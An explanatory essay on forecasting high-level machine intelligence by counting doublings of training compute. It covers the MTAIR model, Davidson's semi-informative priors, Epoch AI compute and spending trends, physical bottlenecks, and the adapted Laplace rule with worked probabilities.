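# Forecasting high-level machine intelligence in doublings of compute: hardware as the main driver of algorithmic progress

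## What is being forecast, and why count in doublings of compute

Forecasters usually predict the year advanced artificial intelligence will arrive directly from a trend or a judgement about how long such inventions take. A smaller group first estimates how many more times the computing power a project can use must double before advanced AI is possible. They assume that better AI methods come mainly from more hardware. To turn their estimate into a year, they then have to guess how fast those doublings will happen.

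The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), run by a group of AI safety researchers, described a version of this method in 2021. The group adapted a probability rule from a report by the researcher Tom Davidson. In its basic form, the rule counts the years of failure to build advanced AI, but the group counted doublings of compute instead. They covered the idea in only a few paragraphs and warned that the forecast dates depend heavily on future trends in computing power.

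### The event

MTAIR forecasts high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that, singly or as a group, can do "almost all economically-relevant information-processing tasks" that humans do, or can learn them quickly by human standards. This definition is broad, since managers, scientists and startup founders all process information for a living, and their work involves unpredictable people and a messy physical world. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson instead forecasts "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. MTAIR's definition has no cost condition, leaves out tasks of no economic importance, and includes machines that can't yet do a task but can learn it quickly.

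Of the differences between the two definitions, the price condition could probably move a forecast date the most. A system that did a lawyer's job for twenty times a lawyer's salary could count towards HLMI, but it would not be AGI in Davidson's sense until computation got cheaper.

MTAIR's team avoided the term AGI because many people think it implies assumptions about the nature of intelligence that not everyone accepts. They use "HLMI" instead, but the large expert survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) uses the same abbreviation for something stricter, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 therefore refers to a harder milestone than MTAIR's.

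### Compute and its doublings

Compute is an amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about five hundred times as much.

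A factor like five hundred is easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five hundred is 2.7 orders of magnitude. It is also almost exactly nine doublings, since 2⁹ is 512. One order of magnitude is about 3.3 doublings. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude or 2.3 doublings a year, or one doubling every 5.2 months.

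Davidson counts doublings of compute instead of FLOP because nobody in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, could have said to within many powers of ten how much effort AGI would take. Percentage increases fit that ignorance, and fixed amounts do not. Suppose that every 10²⁴ FLOP of growth counted as one attempt. With compute growing fivefold a year, four-fifths of all the attempts ever made would fall in the last twelve months, and everything before 2020 would count for almost nothing. In doublings, the step from 10³ to 2 × 10³ FLOP counts as much as the step from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶. This is a substantive choice, since it treats the weak computers of the 1950s and 1960s as having given AI a real chance to succeed.

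### Algorithms and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance for less compute, or better performance for the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In its example, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, from 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 10¹⁸. The word "algorithmic" is a little loose, because much of the saving may come from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

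Such a factor is called a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let it vary with the size of the training run. If the gain is f(C), the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For example, if f(C) = 8 at C = 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method needs 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. At C = 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain might still be 8, or it might be 80. If it is 80, some of the progress that seems to come from a series of new inventions comes from using one old invention in larger training runs.

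Effective compute is compute multiplied by this gain. If a laboratory's compute grows fivefold in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows fifteenfold. That is 3.9 doublings, 2.3 from hardware and 1.6 from algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, distinguishes "physical FLOP" from "effective FLOP". MTAIR counts doublings of physical compute. A count of effective compute would already include the algorithmic gains, so no assumption about where they come from would be needed.

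### Cheaper computation, or more of it

"Hardware progress" can mean two things, and at present one of them runs four times as fast as the other.

A doubling of compute can mean cheaper computation. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar buyers spend on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

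It can also mean more compute per project, which is the fivefold yearly growth above. Better chips account for some of that growth, but not most of it. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* divides the growth of large training runs since 2018, a little over fourfold a year in that sample, into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer runs (1.53 times). On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contribute only about a quarter of the growth. The rest comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, which takes more money and patience than engineering.

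In MTAIR, the compute available to an HLMI project in a given year is the project's budget divided by the cost of compute. If the budget is $100 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, the project has 10²⁶ FLOP. If the budget then doubles and the cost halves, the project has 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is two doublings, only one of which came from cheaper hardware. Counting compute per project rather than per dollar makes a large difference, because compute per dollar doubles about 0.6 times a year and compute per project about 2.3 times.

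The budget in MTAIR's model starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and keeps rising steeply for an uncertain number of years. After that, it grows with the world economy, unless a race or a large government project pushes it higher. A government project would get about 1% of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo and Manhattan programmes. So "hardware" in this method includes how much investors and governments are willing to spend. A funding shortage would slow the doublings even if chips kept improving on schedule. The MTAIR team thought budget cuts were plausible but left them out of the model because they expected budgets to recover before HLMI arrived.

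### A map of disagreements

MTAIR began with a year's funding through the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, and many contributors were volunteers from elsewhere. They started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disputes about AI risk, and expanded it into a network in Analytica, a program for decision models. Each node stands for a disputed question or an uncertain quantity, such as whether companies will race towards HLMI, or how fast compute per dollar will grow once transistors stop shrinking. An arrow between two nodes means that information about the first should change one's estimate of the second. Because the arrows never form a loop, the model cannot represent early AI enriching the economy that pays for later chips, which is a real limitation for a forecast built on compute.

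The team designed the network to take probabilities from experts and turn them into forecasts by random sampling. Very few of those probabilities existed when the posts came out. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last post of the series, the team had so far tried its methods for questioning experts only internally. One method had people sort cards with AI terms into piles to find out whether they understood the terms in the same way, which suggests that the team was still far from collecting the numbers. The summary report that followed, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can incorporate probability estimates, but this description doesn't show how many had been entered.

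Members of the project later built a working numerical model, but of a different argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. In that model, the user picks the time frame. The 2021 posts include some sample figures, which the team called dubious, for the calendar version of the HLMI forecast. For the compute version, they give a formula but no value for its constant, so anyone who wants a date from it has to supply the numbers.

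### Where the assumption enters

One node in the network represents the proposition that hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress. The node is either true or false, and its value changes three calculations of when HLMI will arrive.

The most direct is the trend of algorithmic improvement. For systems built roughly like today's, MTAIR estimates how much compute it would take to train HLMI with current methods, then reduces that estimate as methods improve. By default, the reduction depends on how many years have passed. If hardware drives algorithmic progress, it depends instead on how much the compute available to a project has grown, so more compute both allows a larger training run and reduces the size of the run needed.

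The analogy with other developments is a way to forecast HLMI without estimating what it requires. Following Davidson, the team starts with how often ambitious scientific projects have succeeded, or how often changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution have occurred, and lowers the odds of HLMI after each failed attempt. An attempt is a year by default, or a doubling of compute if hardware is assumed to be the main driver of algorithmic progress.

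MTAIR also extrapolates the trend in automation until it reaches 100%, and the trends in the subfields of AI until enough of them reach human level. For these extrapolations, the assumption changes the horizontal axis from time to the logarithm of compute, so slower growth in compute brings a comparable slowdown in capabilities.

MTAIR's final estimate is a weighted average over its methods. The same node feeds all of them, so averaging gives little of its usual protection against an error in any one method.

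As long as compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a wrong answer does no visible harm. Take a made-up project that needs 10,000 times more effective compute than it has. Let compute grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a middling figure among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, which run from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The gap closes in 3.4 years. It makes no difference whether the threefold gain belongs to the year or to the 2.3 doublings of compute that happened during the year. The two readings come apart only when the growth of compute changes:

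| Growth of compute | Time to close the gap if algorithms follow the calendar | Time to close the gap if algorithms follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.49-fold a year (cheaper chips, flat budget) | 6.2 years | 13.7 years |
| None | 8.4 years | Never |

Compute and time have mostly advanced together, which also makes it hard to tell from past data how much each accounts for algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that most of the gains are explained by compute, with little explained by time.

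The bottom row of the table, where compute stays constant, is an extreme case, and "never" is a strong forecast for it. In a year of constant compute, researchers would still run experiments on the machines they have, read one another's results and clean their data. The compute rule gives no credit for this work because it counts only growth in compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) considers whether language models would keep improving if computing power froze at current levels. A forecast of HLMI depends on the more general question of whether a year without new hardware brings HLMI any closer.

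## How many doublings of compute have passed, and what could slow them

If each doubling of compute counts as one trial, a forecaster has to know C, the number of doublings that have already failed to produce HLMI. C is about 70 if the count starts in 1956, and about 19 if it starts when a training run first used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks.

### From one dollar in 1956 to Grok 4

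Davidson counts doublings of the compute used for the largest AI system to date. The count must start above zero, because growth from zero to any positive amount includes infinitely many doublings. He starts with the amount of computation one dollar bought in 1956, assuming that this would not have been enough for AGI.

Between 1956 and 2020 the price of compute fell by 11 orders of magnitude, or 36.5 doublings of compute per dollar, a figure Davidson took from a draft report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Spending on a single system rose from one dollar to about $4.6 million, the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That adds 22.1 doublings, for a total of about 59. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a dollar bought about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 2020 and, on these figures, about 650,000 FLOP in 1956.

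In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. It used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 10.7 more doublings, which brings C to 69.4. C would reach 70 with a run of 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about one and a half times the compute of Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take about three months.

Laboratories seldom publish the size of their runs, so someone may well have trained a larger model already. The capacity of existing data centres roughly limits how much larger it could be. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but training runs don't reach peak speed. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu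 (2026) assume that the main phase of training runs at 15 to 35% of peak speed on a similar chip. At that rate, three months on the whole of Colossus 2 would give between 1.7 and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two to three doublings more than Grok 4. An unannounced run could therefore put C at 71 or 72, but could hardly put it at 80.

The early history is less certain than the recent part. *Transformative AI and Compute* covers 57 AI systems from 1957 to 2021, whose training compute doubled every 18 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months afterwards. Those rates imply 37 doublings up to 2012 and another 18 by mid-2021, for a total of 55. A single trend line through the same systems has a doubling time of 11.5 months and implies 67 doublings. Davidson's figure of 59 falls between these totals. A gap of twelve doublings is unsurprising, because the systems were loosely selected and most of the compute figures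 are estimates.

Starting the count at $1 of compute is also arbitrary. Starting it at $100 in 1956 would reduce C by 6.6 doublings. Davidson calculated that this change would raise his probability of AGI by 2036 by only about two percentage points.

### Counting price, or all research

In an earlier draft, Davidson counted doublings in compute per dollar instead. That count stands at 37 in 2020 and, if chips have improved by 49% per dollar each year since then, at about 39 by mid-2025. The count for the largest run is 30 doublings higher, entirely because people have spent more on a single system. Davidson switched to the largest run because it reflects both price and spending, as MTAIR's measure does.

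Ideally, he would have counted the total compute that AI research has used to date, but that total is harder to measure and forecast. Most of this compute doesn't go into the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending.

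Counting research compute instead of the largest run changes C by log₂(r₁/r₀), where r₀ is the ratio of research compute to the largest run in 1956 and r₁ is the ratio now. A tenfold ratio today adds 3.3 doublings if the two were equal in 1956, and none if the ratio was already tenfold. Nobody has a good figure for r₀.

The choice has more effect on recent years. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Davidson's scheme counts a trial only when someone uses more compute on one system than anyone has before, so GPT-5 adds nothing to C, however much OpenAI spent on the experiments behind it.

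### Starting when machines matched the brain

Davidson wants to start counting from a date before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. 1956 is the natural choice when counting years, but there is a case for starting much later when counting doublings, since a computer far weaker than a brain may never have had a chance of matching one. He relies on a median estimate by Joe Carlsmith, then a colleague, that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks.

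One late start date is 2000, roughly the first year a billion dollars could buy a machine that fast. The growth rates in *Transformative AI and Compute* imply that the compute used in the largest training run doubled about 25 times between 2000 and GPT-3, which puts the total at about 35 doublings by Grok 4.

Davidson's other late start depends on how much compute developers have actually used. He supposes they would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks, or about 10⁶ seconds, to find its bugs, so the smallest project that could succeed uses 10²¹ FLOP. Training runs probably passed that level around 2016. GPT-3 used 300 times as much, and Grok 4 used about 500,000 times as much, which is 19 doublings. This count is much lower than the one from 2000 because nobody spent a billion dollars on an AI system in 2000.

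| Quantity | Start of the count | Doublings by GPT-3 (2020) | Doublings by Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 of compute in 1956 | 59 | 69 |
| Largest training run | $100 of compute in 1956 | 52 | 63 |
| Largest training run | The year 2000 | 25 | 35 |
| Largest training run | A run of 10²¹ FLOP | 8 | 19 |
| Compute per dollar | 1956 | 37 | 39 |

The start date matters far more than any error in measuring the runs. Davidson gave half his weight to the late start in his compute forecasts, because he found the two-week argument plausible for anyone who already thinks compute is an important driver of progress. The argument assumes that no clever program could work with much less computation than the brain uses, and it depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, the last count for the largest run drops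 from 19 to about 16.

Recent years account for a larger share of the doublings when the count starts later. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the number of doublings counted from 1956 rose by less than a fifth, while the number counted from 10²¹ FLOP more than doubled.

### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. The cost of training rises about 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured rate. Larger spending contributes 1.8 doublings a year and cheaper computation contributes 0.6.

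The total computing power of AI chips sold is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Chips sold each quarter have grown in combined computing power by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capital spending by the big cloud companies is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in early 2026 that this spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is growth of about 60% a year. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, it would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

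Individual laboratories have grown faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what is available for training.

A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply only if the laboratory takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Starting from 12.5%, three doublings of OpenAI's share would give it all of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute therefore has to stop growing faster than the supply within a few years, though it can keep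 growing at the same rate as the supply.

### Davidson's path to 2036

In his report, Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. On his conservative path, the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, about 22 times as much as GPT-3. The lower price contributes 6.6 doublings of compute and the larger budget 4.4, for a total of 11.1, or a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

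Grok 4 covered 10.7 of those doublings in five years instead of sixteen. No publicly known training run has quite passed the compute that the conservative path projects for 2036, but a run 30% larger than Grok 4 would. Colossus 2 could complete one in two to five weeks, and it would be surprising if no laboratory had completed a run that large by now.

Davidson went wrong mostly by underestimating spending. Chips have improved somewhat faster than he expected, but at 49% a year they account for only about 2.9 of the 10.7 doublings. Larger budgets and better use of the chips account for the rest. He gave this path slightly more weight than his aggressive one. In the aggressive path, the largest run of 2036 costs $100 billion and uses 21 doublings more compute than GPT-3. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run with that much compute would come around the start of 2030.

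### Money and lead times

Spending is the largest component of growth in compute and the hardest to sustain. If Anthropic's compute spending, now close to $40 billion a year, kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. In early 2028 it would pass the budget that MTAIR's model allows a large government project, which would be around $300 billion in the United States.

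*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that rapid funding growth will end in about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth in compute for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, would then take until about 2050. With flat budgets, compute would grow by only the 0.6 doublings a year that come from cheaper computation. How much that would delay HLMI depends on what drives algorithmic progress besides compute.

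Growth in compute could slow well before investors run out of money. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Second and Ho (2025) expect investors to pay for a larger system, put it on the market and look at the returns before deciding on the next one. Each increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and selling its product, so the increases come further apart.

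A gigawatt-scale data centre now takes about 2.1 years to build. At fivefold growth per year, training runs become 29 times larger in that time, so a company that wants to stay on the trend has to commit money to a site for runs of that size before it has seen what the next model earns. If construction took three years, runs would become 125 times larger. Construction time limits how many chips a project can use, and it could do so even if every investor were optimistic.

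On its trends dashboard, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute and its costs as set to continue through 2030. This is hard to reconcile with Second and Ho's forecast of a slowdown soon, and the evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending has kept rising three- or fourfold a year, but in September 2026 the largest known training run was still that of a 2025 model, although the trend implied a clearly larger one by then. Secrecy may explain this, or the laboratories may be using more of their compute to run experiments and serve customers.

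### Sites, chips and electricity

The largest single site limits the size of a training run unless the developer can train across several sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That means capacity at the largest site would grow about 3.4-fold a year, probably in jumps. According to the newsletter *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI's researchers expect no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much before the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend by early 2028.

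Longer runs have made up some of the difference, but they can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training and warns that an end to this trend could slow the growth of compute after 2027. A run uses the chips and methods available when it starts, so starting earlier means using worse ones. Suppose that chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, and that a model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run that begins L years before that date starts with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(1.5L), because ln 1.49 + ln 3 is about 1.5. The run's effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−1.5L), which peaks at L = 1/1.5 years, or eight months. A developer with more than eight months left does better to wait until eight months before the date. Once runs stop lengthening, the growth of compute will slow by about 0.8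 doublings a year, a third of the present fivefold annual growth, unless developers add chips faster.

Shortages of high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory that sit beside the processor) and advanced packaging (the step that joins the memory to the processor) limited AI chip production in 2025, while processors were not in short supply. Such shortages can ease quickly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s in one quarter, more than all of Colossus 2.

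Epoch AI projects that chip supply in 2030 would allow a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The central figure is 10.8 doublings above Grok 4's training compute, and the range is 7.6 to 13.3 doublings. Training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach the central figure in five years, so chip production, considered alone, would allow growth close to the present trend. The projection doesn't show that anyone will pay for such a run.

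Electricity also limits the number of chips that can run. The Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. The low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030 assumes a supply equal to 20 million H100s. At New Carlisle's efficiency, these would draw 31 gigawatts, as much as about 31 million American homes. The high end, 400 million, would draw about 630 gigawatts, more than the United States uses on average. Newer chips will need less power for the same work, but the high end still looks implausible unless they become several times more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names energy and data as bottlenecks that could slow AI progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030.

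A shortage of data need not stop compute from doubling, but it would make each doubling add less capability than earlier ones did. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expects it to grow by only 50% by 2030, with images, audio and video perhaps tripling the usable total. An efficient run needs data roughly in proportion to the square root of its compute, so ten more doublings require about 32 times as much data. A developer who runs out can still repeat data or build a bigger model, and the run still counts as a doubling in C.

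### The price of computation

Cheaper computation is the slowest component of growth, and the only one that could in principle continue for decades on a fixed budget. MTAIR's hardware module divides future growth in compute per dollar into stages. The first lasts until engineers can no longer fit many more transistors onto flat silicon chips, and both its growth rate and the year it ends are uncertain. Compute per dollar then grows at a new rate, and this growth could come from stacked chips, optical computing, more specialised hardware or better manufacturing. Some forecasters expect it to be as fast as before, while others expect it to slow considerably or stop.

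Each year after the transition, the module includes some chance that growth ends for good, because of technical obstacles or because research and factories have become too expensive. If this chance is 5% a year and compute per dollar improves by 49% a year until growth ends, growth lasts 20 years on average and adds 11 or 12 doublings. If the chance is 10%, growth adds about six doublings. Frontier training runs have gained about six doublings of compute in less than three years, mostly through higher spending.

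The module's final barrier is Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. New Carlisle uses roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation at peak speed, which is some 500 million times the limit for one bit, or 29 doublings. But one operation erases many bits, and if it erases about 500, the limit is 20 doublings away.

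If energy efficiency improved as fast as chip performance per dollar does now, chips would reach that limit in about 35 years. The limit applies to energy, not to the price of chips, and engineers could avoid it with reversible computing, which computes without erasing bits. MTAIR's module allows for this but leaves out quantum computing and the chance that specialised chips will help some routes to HLMI more than others.

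## The probability rule, with doublings in place of years

About 70 doublings of compute have failed to produce HLMI. To forecast from that count, we have to decide how much each failure should lower the chance that the next doubling succeeds. Davidson and MTAIR both adapt the rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Laplace's rule

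Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of a sunrise. For an invention, each year or each doubling of compute is a trial with the same unknown probability p of success, and every trial so far has failed.

Laplace expressed complete ignorance by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. The chance of f failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ᶠ over all those values, which is 1/(f + 1). The chance of f + 1 failures in a row is 1/(f + 2). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (f + 1)/(f + 2), the chance that the next trial fails after f failures, so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(f + 2).

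Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the formula with virtual trials. The forecaster pretends to have seen one success and one failure before the real trials began, and uses the share of successes among all trials, real and virtual, as the probability of success. Without the virtual success, anything that had never happened would get a probability of zero.

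Between 1956 and 2020, 64 years passed without AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/66 for the following year and about 20% for AGI by 2036. Davidson objects that the same rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and anyone could have known this in 1956. Correcting the early optimism also lowers today's forecast for 2036 below 20%.

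Laplace's rule gives an even stranger result when it counts doublings instead of years. If the count starts at one dollar of compute, the first doubling brings the total to two dollars, and the rule gives a 50% chance that this would have been enough for high-level machine intelligence.

The rule also assigns a 50% chance of success to the first trial whatever its size, so changing the length of a trial changes the forecast even when the facts about AI stay the same. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. With two-year trials it is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

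### Davidson's general rule

Davidson keeps the virtual trials but lets the forecaster choose how many there are. Suppose there are v virtual successes among vN virtual trials, so that the chance of success on the first real trial is 1/N. After f real failures there are still v successes, now among vN + f trials, and the chance for the next trial is v/(vN + f), or

1/(N + f/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1. A forecaster who thinks the invention will be hard picks a larger N.

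The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of ten thousand tosses and to a bent coin that nobody has tossed. Ten tails in a row should lower their estimate much more for the bent coin. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/1100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10.

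Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, mostly because the resulting updates seem about right to him. If p were 1/100, a hundred failures in a row would happen 37% of the time. That is a little surprising, so he thinks it should lower the estimate below 1/110, but not nearly as far as 1/1100.

MTAIR's formulas contain no v, which amounts to setting v = 1 and reduces the rule to 1/(N + f). Its calendar rule gives HLMI a chance of 1/(Y + m) in a year that follows Y years of failure, and its compute rule gives a chance of 1/(C + n) for a doubling that follows C failed doublings. The constants m and n both play the role of N, and n depends on how many doublings one would have expected, before anyone had tried, that HLMI would take.

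### What follows from 70 failures

Write M for n − 1. The first doubling fails with probability 1 − 1/n, which is M/(M + 1). If it does, the second fails with probability (M + 1)/(M + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of no HLMI in the first C doublings = M/(M + C).

This is one-half when C = M, so M is the prior median, the number of doublings within which the forecaster originally gave HLMI an even chance.

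To look ahead from C failures, divide the chance of surviving C + k doublings without HLMI by the chance of surviving C. The result is (M + C)/(M + C + k), and therefore

chance of HLMI in the next k doublings = k/(C + M + k).

This probability reaches one-half when k = C + M, so the median wait started at M doublings and has grown by one doubling with each failure.

With C = 70 and, for illustration, M = 40, the chance of getting this far without HLMI was 40/110, or 36%. Its absence so far is therefore somewhat unlikely under this prior, but not very surprising. The chance that HLMI arrives in the next doubling is 1/111, or about 0.9%, and the chance that it arrives within the next ten is 10/120, or 8.3%. The chance reaches 50% after 110 more doublings.

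The effect of the 70 failures depends on v. The first-trial probability is 1/41 throughout the table. The last column shows the limit as v grows, where the forecaster is certain that p is 1/41, so the failures don't change the estimate.

| Further doublings | v = 0.5 | v = 1 (MTAIR) | p known to be 1/41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 8.3% | 22% |
| 50 | 20% | 31% | 71% |
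| 110 | 33% | 50% | 93% |

The first two columns differ partly because a smaller v also pushes the prior median above 40. Raising the first-trial probability to bring the median back to 40 gives about 5.5% for the next ten doublings, still well below 8.3%. Using a v of 0.5 instead of 1, a choice Davidson leaves to personal judgment, therefore lowers the probability by about a third.

The 110 doublings would multiply compute by about 10³³ and end with a training run of roughly 10⁶⁰ FLOP, so they shouldn't be read as a projection of how compute will grow. Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A forecaster who is confident that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough is setting an upper limit on the compute needed. The rule can't include such a limit, and its tail is so long that the average number of doublings to wait is infinite.

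Davidson recommends that someone with an end-point in mind spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude of compute. In his example, 80% of it lies between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 4% for each order of magnitude, and the remaining 20% lies beyond. Training runs have now covered about six of those twenty orders of magnitude. The next ten doublings would then have a 16% chance of producing HLMI, about twice the figure in the base example. The chance per doubling would also rise with each failure, because fewer orders of magnitude would remain, whereas under the compute rule it always falls.

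HLMI might also be impossible, whereas the rule makes it certain to arrive eventually if the doublings never stop. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. In the base example, 70 failures would raise that 10% to 23% and cut the chance for the next ten doublings from 8.3% to 6.4%. This correction lowers the forecast most for very optimistic priors, because somebody who expected AGI almost at once has more reason to conclude, after decades of failure, that it can't be done. When Davidson gave impossibility 20% and counted in years, a first-trial probability of 1/50 led to a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, but 1/10 led to only 5.9%.

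### When years and doublings give the same dates

Suppose that compute has doubled g times a year since the start date and will go on doing so. After Y years, C = gY, and the chance of no HLMI so far is M/(M + gY). Dividing top and bottom by g turns this into

(M/g)/((M/g) + Y).

That is the calendar rule with a prior median of M/g years, or m = M/g + 1. As long as g stays constant, the two rules give the same probability for every period.

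Compute has doubled seventy times in the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop, so g, the number of doublings per year, has averaged one. The base example therefore corresponds to a calendar rule with a median of 40 years. If compute kept doubling once a year, both rules would give a probability of 8.3% for the next ten years.

At the present pace of 2.3 doublings a year, ten years contain 23 doublings, and the compute rule gives a 17% chance. The calendar rule gives 8.3% whatever the pace. If budgets stayed flat, there would be only 0.6 doublings a year, and the compute rule would give 5%. The yearly chance is roughly g/(C + M), where g is the current number of doublings a year, so it is roughly proportional to that pace.

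At 2.3 doublings a year, 110 doublings take 47 years. If the count of years starts in 1956, no choice of m makes the calendar rule give the same answer, because the years of failure and the prior median would have to add up to 47, and 70 years have already passed.

Davidson's own forecasts diverge in the same way. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% with years as trials and 15% with compute. Most of the increase came from the many doublings he expected before 2036, and some from the late start date.

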